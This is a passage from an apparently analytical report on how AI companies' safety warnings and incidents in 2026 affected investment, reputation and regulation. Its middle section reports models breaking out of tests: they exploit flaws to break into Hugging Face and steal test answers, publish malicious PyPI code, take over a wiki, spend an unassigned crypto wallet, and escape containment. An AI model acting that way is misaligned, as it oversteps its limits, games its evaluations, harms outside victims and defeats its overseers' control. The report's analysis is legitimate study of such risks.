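CSIS concluded that concerns about Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". The major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), written for AEI, describes an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies are formally free to release their models but have to satisfy officials whose standards are secret.

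The two disagree less than they appear to. CSIS was assessing the order alone, while Rinehart wrote in mid-July, after the recall of Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6. CSIS is right about the text of the order. Rinehart better describes what companies faced that summer, although two cases in one month do not yet amount to much of a regime. The promise in section 3(c) was also narrower than it sounded. It means only that section 3 doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and Lutnick imposed a licence under a different law ten days after Trump signed the order.

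It was awkward for Anthropic to complain, because days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government now had that power, but without the protection he had asked for. Fable 5 was taken off the market even though it had gone through the government's review, which gives other companies less reason to bring their findings to officials.

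The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, saw a concentration of power, and there was some in both government and industry. In government, Lutnick personally decided who could use the world's most capable hacking model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the restriction had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). In industry, a report from one of Anthropic's own investors was enough to set off the recall, and CSIS thought technology executives' objections had helped stall the order in May.

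Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off European customers a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to secure its own AI. That is an argument for more capability investment, though the American restriction prompted it, not the danger Anthropic had warned about.

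## The warnings and incidents of autumn 2026

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know which model the agent had used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test.

By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had described more than twenty incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and both companies' chief executives had called for slower development. The agents in these incidents chose real targets that their testers had never meant them to attack, whereas people chose Claude's targets in the 2025 espionage case. This makes the incidents the clearest examples of loss of control among the nine cases, though the damage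 was small.

### Agents that got out of their tests

OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could develop cyberattacks, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The test computers could reach the outside world only through a service for installing software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through the research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers from its database so they could cheat on the test.

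Within weeks of the incident, people were using an alarm about out-of-control agents to argue for wider access to strong models. OpenAI wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", an explicit capability signal, and in the same post encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the break-in as proof that every defender needs broad access to AI. Willison (2026) thought it made the strongest case yet that unequal access to strong models was making software harder to secure.

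The disclosure also usefully prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the same day. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The two that Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

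In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. It tried to get in by publishing a malicious program on PyPI, a real public library of software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find the money for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider it could use. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

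In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It partly retracted this in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The model's reasoning was persuasive enough that a new automated monitor, tested on the record afterwards, also accepted that the target was simulated. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It found no attempt at concealment and no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

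OpenAI's list of incidents had grown to 19 by 16 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked it. The model's reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but it downloaded the data anyway. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent the money on something it needed, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen it. Most of the incidents dated from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find or report them.

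At least one incident became public against OpenAI's wishes, if its employees' account is right. A group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. In the Reuters story, unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. On 16 September it announced its own framework. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process was still internal and voluntary.

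### Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's pauses

Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic on 8 September with a post on X. He called for a pause in development and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

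Coxon's post only gave a warning. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), Jones, a writer for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complained that the post gave little detail and no evidence. The July incidents had provided some evidence that companies could temporarily lose control of an agent, but none that this would lead to extinction.

The push for a slowdown began before the post, which got far more attention than its contents can explain. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI had also slowed down before the post. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence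 that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not pass the extra cost on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down.

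Within a month, Anthropic changed its position, at least on what the industry as a whole should do. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September saying that companies must pace the frontier, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 version of ChatGPT because heavy use of Astra was leaving it short of computing power. The warnings evidently did not put customers off, and the release of a stronger model is enough to explain their enthusiasm.

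On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause lasted only eleven days, but no alarm in the earlier cases had led a company to stop training at all. When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind.

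### Share listings, revenue and commitments

Both companies were hoping to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so the timing looks bad to anyone who suspects that alarm about AI attracts investment.

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November gives a way to check. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had revenue of $17 billion from July to September, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But growth over the previous quarter had slowed to about 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent the quarter before. Working backwards:

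- April to June: 17 ÷ 1.47 ≈ $11.6 billion
- January to March: 11.6 ÷ 2.44 ≈ $4.7 billion

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by roughly $7 billion in the spring and $5 billion in the summer. The summer increase was smaller even though that quarter included the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, which counts against the idea that frightening disclosures brought in customers. This is only a rough test, since most of the September warnings came too late to affect many contracts, and a shortage of computing power may have limited sales. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

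Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast before anyone had heard of Mythos, so the announcement's timing at the start of the spring quarter is only weak evidence for the view, which would fit the capability-signal argument, that alarms bring in revenue when they are about skill but not when they are about recklessness. The Hugging Face and PyPI incidents also weaken that view because they displayed both.

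The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the summer's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Companies negotiate contracts of this size over months, so the September warnings probably had little to do with them. But the commitments are relevant to Amodei's call for a slowdown, because Anthropic will owe the money whether or not it is allowed to train stronger models. This gives it a strong financial reason to prefer a short, shared delay to a long pause.

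In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause.

AI share prices provide little evidence of how the disclosures affected investors, because the disclosures were spread over three months full of new models, and no single day suits an event study. Prices had recently fallen when the Bank of England warned in late November that they still looked "stretched" on some measures. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was worried about debt and about whether AI would deliver the profits investors expected,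 concerns that have little to do with agents breaking out of tests. The borrowing shows that the tests had not deterred lenders.

### The marketing charge and Alexander's answer

Altman had accused Anthropic of selling Mythos through fear in April. By September, critics were making the same charge against his company too.

Richard Seymour applied the term "criti-hype" to the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that the predictions of doom depend on forgetting this. This objection to the extinction scenario deserves an answer, but it matters much less for the incidents, because Hugging Face lost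 its data regardless of whether the models had goals.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, because if it can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. This finding fits poorly with his main claim, since one would expect at least a hint of danger in the commercials if danger sold the product so well.

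According to an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), both companies wanted influence over policy before the midterm elections and new capital before their listings, and they used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its pause in training.

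In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He called all the stories about hidden motives "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

Experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn people, and Yoshua Bengio. Others risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up more.

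The executives were also worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked publicly about getting companies to cooperate so that they wouldn't race, and hired an adviser to work on it. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the adviser's proposals by repeatedly asking how the company would raise more money and win.

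Alexander's remaining reason, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. After Anthropic warned about Mythos, a government order took its best model off the market, and the company's most persistent critic in Washington has used the warnings against it ever since.

All this is strong evidence of sincerity. Amodei is very unlikely to have been preparing publicity in 2013 for a share sale in 2026. But old beliefs don't rule out newer motives, and a sincere executive still chooses when to publish and what to emphasise. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Kokotajlo denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he thought many risked being too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

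But the careful critics had not accused anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Their claim is about what investors do, so Alexander's evidence about Amodei's beliefs doesn't refute it.

A fund manager who reads a chief executive's warning about how dangerous their model is learns the same thing about the model whether the executive is terrified or bluffing. If anything, sincerity should strengthen the warning's effect on investors. Coxon's lost shares make his warning more believable, and with it the claim that Anthropic is building something enormously powerful. But the evidence from prices, revenue and deals in autumn 2026 is thin, and it does not show a rise caused by fear.

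Sincere fear can also speed up development without persuading any investor, and the more sincere the fear, the stronger this effect. In a later essay, Alexander defended a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then spend their lead on making it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want to dominate the technology. Both groups think that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so both conclude that they must build it first. Musk reasoned in much the same way when he founded xAI.

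Jones, by contrast, worries that constant talk of apocalypse has left the public unable to tell a real warning from publicity by a company preparing to list its shares. He accepts that a rogue AI could attack critical infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. He offers no measurements of this effect on the public, but if he is right, the warnings would weaken support for the rules that he and the companies both say they want.

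### "Not a safe AI company"

The companies' claim to be cautious rests partly on having published the incidents themselves. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, then listed four ways in which its own incidents differed, all of them favourable to Anthropic. For example, it had found them through its own review, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. By September, Anthropic had dropped the claim that its incidents were mainly operational failures. It had also re-run the newest model and found that it usually continued the attack, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

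Anthropic's response to the incidents included a product announcement. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without keeping their data. This would have pleased those who objected to the 30-day storage introduced with Fable 5. Selling better safeguards after an accident is reasonable, and it also shows how a safety failure can lead to a new product feature.

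Others doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic should lead on the rules. OpenAI had set out plans for industry-led standards "with or without government support" and for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argued that regulation is necessary but should not be left to the two companies. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blamed fear of superintelligence for decisions that made AI less transparent and concentrated it in fewer hands.

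On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they counted more than a thousand signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

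The Center had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction that Amodei signed in 2023, so this criticism came from people who share his fears. Some signatories, however, wanted AI to advance faster and presumably had other grievances. Anthropic had told people that the technology could kill them, and many concluded that a company that believes this should not be building it. The list of signatures therefore shows the limits of warning as a way to gain trust, although it can't show what customers or most specialists think.

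The warnings did not persuade the White House either. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, though he still met AI executives, including Amodei, on 29 September. David Sacks called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, an accusation he had been making for a year.

### Present harms and the bills in Congress

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers that already exist. She gave the example of the military, which already uses AI systems to kill people. The article also listed surveillance, the environmental harm from data centres and the agents' own hacking among the neglected subjects.

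Her objection is stronger for some of these subjects than for others. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned that autumn on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Talk of extinction had therefore not driven present harms out of politics, as Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments had also suggested. Military use is her best example. It had been front-page news in February, when Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, but the main bills that followed the September warnings would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which does not supervise the armed forces.

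The agents' hacking, by contrast, got a quick response. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face incident as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The incident did not prompt the bill, though. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before the break-in became public.

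By early December, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The table compares all four with what went wrong in July, when models attacked outsiders during testing.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Bearing on agents that escape from tests |
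|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers must be able to slow or shut down their strongest models on government orders | Could stop an escaped agent, but developers need not report incidents that occur in structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluators might notice a reckless model |
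| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval comes after most internal testing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Covers both the testing and the harm to outsiders |

The SAFE AI Act is the best evidence against policy displacement. Its liability rule describes almost exactly what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face and what Claude did to the security company, and inspectors inside a laboratory could examine models that the public never sees. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that starts at release, like the MONITOR Act's, would not have covered it.

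The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing resembles the one in California's SB 53. The exemption made sense when the alarming results came from tests involving fictional companies and affairs, but since July it has left a large gap, because a test can now injure someone who isn't part of it.

None of these proposals was law, and the SAFE AI draft would delay most of its measures by 18 months. Any of them would need the signature of a president who had called the danger a hoax. The lawyer Matthew Butterick had complained in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios convey fear without showing a path to realistic policy, though he accepted that agents hacking their way out of containers was plausible and already happening. The bills partly support his complaint, since their most specific clauses deal with the kind of thing the agents did, while the vaguest, on limiting the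 growth of capabilities, is the closest to what Coxon had asked for.

Since 2 August the European Union's AI Act had allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI filed a report with EU regulators about the German wiki, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over the agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers thought the act's exemption for research might protect the companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

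## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The escaped agents bring the number of cases to nine.

| Case | Who showed what | Danger | Investment afterwards, and the best rival explanation | Change in standing | Rule that followed | Does the rule address what people saw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI withheld its own text generator | Misuse, predicted | Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI; it feared falling behind Google | OpenAI won attention and annoyed many researchers | No American law on text generators | No rule |
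| Bing and GPT-4, 2023 | Users met a hostile chatbot; OpenAI published a test in which GPT-4 lied | Loss of control | Large deals for Anthropic and others; ChatGPT's popularity | OpenAI gained in the Senate | Executive Order 14110 | Partly, through general testing and reporting |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Outsiders removed its safety training | Misuse | Meta spent more; it had said so beforehand | Meta looked worse than its closed rivals | A federal study, but no restriction | Partly; it covered open weights, not weak safeguards in general |
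| Gemini and Grok, 2024–26 | Users found offensive pictures and posts | Embarrassing output; misuse | Alphabet spent more, as planned; xAI got a price reported weeks earlier | Google lost; xAI lost little with investors or the Pentagon | US order on biased models; EU ban on "nudification" | Order: mostly not. Ban: yes |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Cisco and university researchers jailbroke R1 | Misuse | American cloud companies spent more; spending was already rising | DeepSeek looked uniquely careless | Bans on government devices | No; they deal with data and China |
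| Claude, 2025 | Anthropic reported blackmail in tests and a real hacking campaign | Loss of control; misuse | Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold; revenue grew about as fast | A House committee praised Anthropic; a White House adviser attacked it | California's SB 53, already in draft | Largely, but it exempts results from tests |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic withheld a model skilled at hacking | Misuse | A $965 billion valuation; revenue had more than tripled | Anthropic gained with the White House | Trump's order of 2 June | Yes for hacking; no for the model's own conduct |
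| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon reported a jailbreak | Misuse | Anthropic's revenue kept growing; demand was already strong | Anthropic lost | An export restriction, lifted after 18 days | No; it sorted users by nationality |
| Escaped agents, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models | Loss of control | Anthropic's growth slowed; computing power was short | More than a thousand people called Anthropic unsafe | Bills, none of them law by early December | One draft does |

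Investment hardly varies across the cases. It continued after one company's chatbot praised Hitler and after another's model proved expert at hacking, so a rise in investment is not evidence that alarm caused it. Standing and rules vary more, and a few cases are similar enough to compare directly.

### Frightening power and embarrassing failure

Anthropic's valuation per dollar of revenue fell across both the blackmail-test and Mythos disclosures. If investors treat danger as a sign of skill, Mythos should have raised what they would pay for the company, while the blackmail tests should not have. Any premium for a frightening skill was therefore too small to see in the funding rounds.

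Share prices did react to some of these events, but mostly according to which companies' business was at risk. Alphabet's shares fell after an embarrassment with its own product, and security companies' shares fell when Anthropic's product looked able to replace theirs. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found something similar in an exploratory event study of AI news from early 2026. Around 24 February, the sharpest losses were among the companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. Trading also became much heavier in a comparison group, so investors seem to have been distinguishing between business models rather than just selling on any AI news.

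Larger samples give the backfire claim little support. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) uses the daily prices of 15 American technology companies from March 2004 to March 2024. It removes shocks that hit every sector, then ranks days by how volatile the 15 shares were together. None of the 20 largest shocks fell in 2019, the year of GPT-2, or in 2023, the year of Bing's chatbot and the open letters.

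That is evidence against a sudden shock to the whole group, but not against a smaller or slower effect. The measure is also rough: it barely registers Nvidia, and Campos-Martins concedes that it is hard to find news that matches the dates. For example, the paper links the shock of 24 July 2020 to GPT-3, but Intel had announced the evening before that its next generation of chips would be late, and its shares fell 16 per cent.

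*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studied companies that use AI, excluding technology firms, and sorted them by ESG score, a rating of environmental, social and governance conduct. Over the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9 per cent and the best-rated fifth about +1 per cent. The effect was stronger among companies more exposed to AI and was most closely tied to ratings for data privacy. Options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for companies that managed social risks badly, but analysts' profit forecasts did not diverge.

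ChatGPT's release was news about AI's usefulness as well as its risks. A cleaner test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman and journalists attributed this to a dispute over safety. Companies with poor ratings lagged again. This suggests that worry about AI makes investors warier of firms that may use it carelessly, which is roughly what the people raising alarms would want. But it did not keep those shares down. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated and bet against the best-rated returned about 55 per cent over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as investors' reward for bearing the risk, but investors may just have stopped worrying.

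*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the most dramatic figure, an average abnormal loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents. This figure deserves the least weight because the study covered only five firms, so one collapse could account for most of the loss.

All such studies depend on what the analyst uses as the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company can move others and distort the index meant to represent normal trading. The day Nvidia lost 17 per cent in January 2025 is a good example. Nvidia made up between 6 and 7 per cent of the S&P 500, so its own fall accounts for about 1.1 points of the index's 1.5-point drop. The other companies together fell by only about 0.4 per cent. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as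 the market, leaving it out of the index changes its abnormal return from −14 per cent to:

−17 − (2 × −0.4) ≈ −16 per cent

A steady upward drift is also a problem. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that an important part of the extra return on AI-exposed shares built up gradually, not only around model releases.

None of these studies sampled alarming demonstrations. The closest is Shen's work on news of AI misuse, which found no reliable effect. A direct test would sort several dozen demonstrations beforehand into displays of skill and displays of sloppiness, then compare the two groups' abnormal returns.

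### Who breaks the news

OpenAI itself disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face and won praise from Anthropic. Reuters broke the story of the German wiki, and much of the attention went to whether OpenAI had pressed employees to keep quiet.

Anthropic had a similar experience with officials. Its own warning about Mythos in April helped repair its relations with the White House. In June, an Amazon report about what seems to have been a much smaller problem led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. The two events aren't directly comparable, because the April warning had already made officials nervous.

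Companies that disclose a problem first benefit mainly with people who know enough to make comparisons. Headlines about blackmail named only Claude until Anthropic tested its rivals' models, and a senator sent Meta a critical letter within two days of the company disclosing a break-in by its own model.

To find out whether the wider public trusts a company more after a confession, researchers would have to survey people about named companies before and after the disclosure, including a rival that had disclosed nothing. A single poll on trust in AI companies can't separate the effect of one disclosure from that of years of other news. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments measured how people rated dangers, not companies. In the nine cases, the evidence about the companies' standing consists of a safety index, some contracts, politicians' remarks and a list of signatures, all of which reflect the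 views of small and unusual groups.

### Familiar harms and unfamiliar ones

Anthropic's April disclosures about Mythos allow the closest comparison of misuse with loss of control because they covered both. But Trump's order dealt only with hacking, the misuse risk.

Officials have responded to loss of control as well as misuse. In the autumn of 2026, out-of-control agents broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress cited or proposed bills about them within days. The break-in was also an ordinary computer crime with a real victim, so the familiarity of the harm seems to matter more to officials than whether a person or a model was responsible.

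Regulators acted within weeks on the sexual images Grok generated, which existing or planned laws covered. Grok's praise of Hitler led to no comparable action, although Trump's order on biased models seems to apply. An applicable rule therefore isn't enough if officials don't want to use it.

Courts also tend to deal with what existing law recognises. A copyright owner has an obvious claim to bring, but someone harmed by an unreliable model may not. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared American federal court opinions on AI with recorded AI incidents. Intellectual property made up 29 per cent of the opinions, while the closest category of incident made up 0.2 per cent of the incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 per cent of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions.

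A study of federal documents suggests that the emphasis on hacking in Trump's order was not new. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how fully 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents covered 24 kinds of risk. The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Security, robustness and failures of governance got more attention than most social, environmental and emerging risks, such as those from AI agents interacting with each other. The documents all predate Mythos, so the warning reached a government that was already more inclined to think about security. The scores measure how much officials wrote about each risk, including in bills that never passed, not whether the documents protected anyone.

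State legislatures were busy with other subjects. Their AI bills rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted the laws that states had enacted by 1 July:

| Subject | Laws enacted, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All AI laws | 109 |
| Companion chatbots and similar | 14 |
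| AI in health insurance | At least 6 |
| The most powerful models | 1 narrow provision, protecting whistleblowers in Connecticut |
| Data centres (counted separately) | 28 |

Illinois legislators had also passed a bill on the most powerful models, and it was awaiting the governor's decision. Even counting that bill, about one state law in fifty dealt with extinction or hacking, the dangers in most of the nine cases, so these had clearly not taken over the agenda.

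Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed that year. Brennen suggests that Trump's position influenced which subjects succeeded, which is a different explanation from the crowding out that critics had predicted. In December 2025 Trump had threatened to challenge state AI laws but said that rules on child safety and data centres should be left alone, and those two subjects flourished. Brennen adds that both would have attracted attention anyway.

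Counts like these depend heavily on definitions. Free State Foundation (2026) found 22 chatbot bills in March, alongside 188 on deepfakes, while Brennen found more than 100 chatbot bills by July. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills in 2025 because it included only those likely to affect private companies directly. The number of laws is also a poor measure of their force, since one law on powerful models could matter more than a dozen requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

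### Governance by streetlight

Three of the side effects (investment, reputation and misdirected rules) involve dangers that people have heard about. The recall of Fable 5 raised the possibility of a fourth, in which a company finds something dangerous and keeps it secret.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this problem "governance by streetlight" in *The Next Mythos Moments* (July 2026), presumably after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Officials regulate the dangers they happen to hear of, while the dangers that developers conceal go unregulated. In policy displacement, by contrast, officials know about the problem they neglect.

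Their example is a company that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. No law requires it to tell the government, and it has just watched officials shut down a competitor's product over a weakness that the competitor considered minor. Its executives might hesitate to report what they found. Silence would also do more harm than it would with hacking abilities, because a few weeks' notice may be enough to fix software, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer.

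The choice facing such a company can be put simply. Keeping quiet pays if:

cost of disclosing > chance of discovery × cost of being found out

If disclosure would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales and being found out would cost $500 million, staying silent is cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent (100 ÷ 500). The recall of Fable 5 raised the expected cost of disclosing for every developer.

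Companies kept disclosing incidents after the recall. Anthropic's July report is the best evidence, because the two victims the company had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins and might never have. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is weaker evidence, since the victim had already announced the attack and might have traced it. But the number of disclosures can't show how much companies kept hidden.

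*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of what companies tell investors, has the same difficulty. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after them. In half the cases, the company never mentioned the type of risk involved. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

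These omissions needn't be concealment, because American securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The matching is also lenient, since it counts a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because the incidents come from databases that rely on news coverage, any incident a company successfully hid is missing. But disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

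Several legal duties could make silence less attractive, though each leaves something out.

| Duty | Who learns of the danger | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws of 2025 | State regulators, through reports of serious incidents | In California, deception that appears only in a test designed to bring it out |
| Connecticut's whistleblower protection | Whoever an employee tells | Anything that no employee reports |
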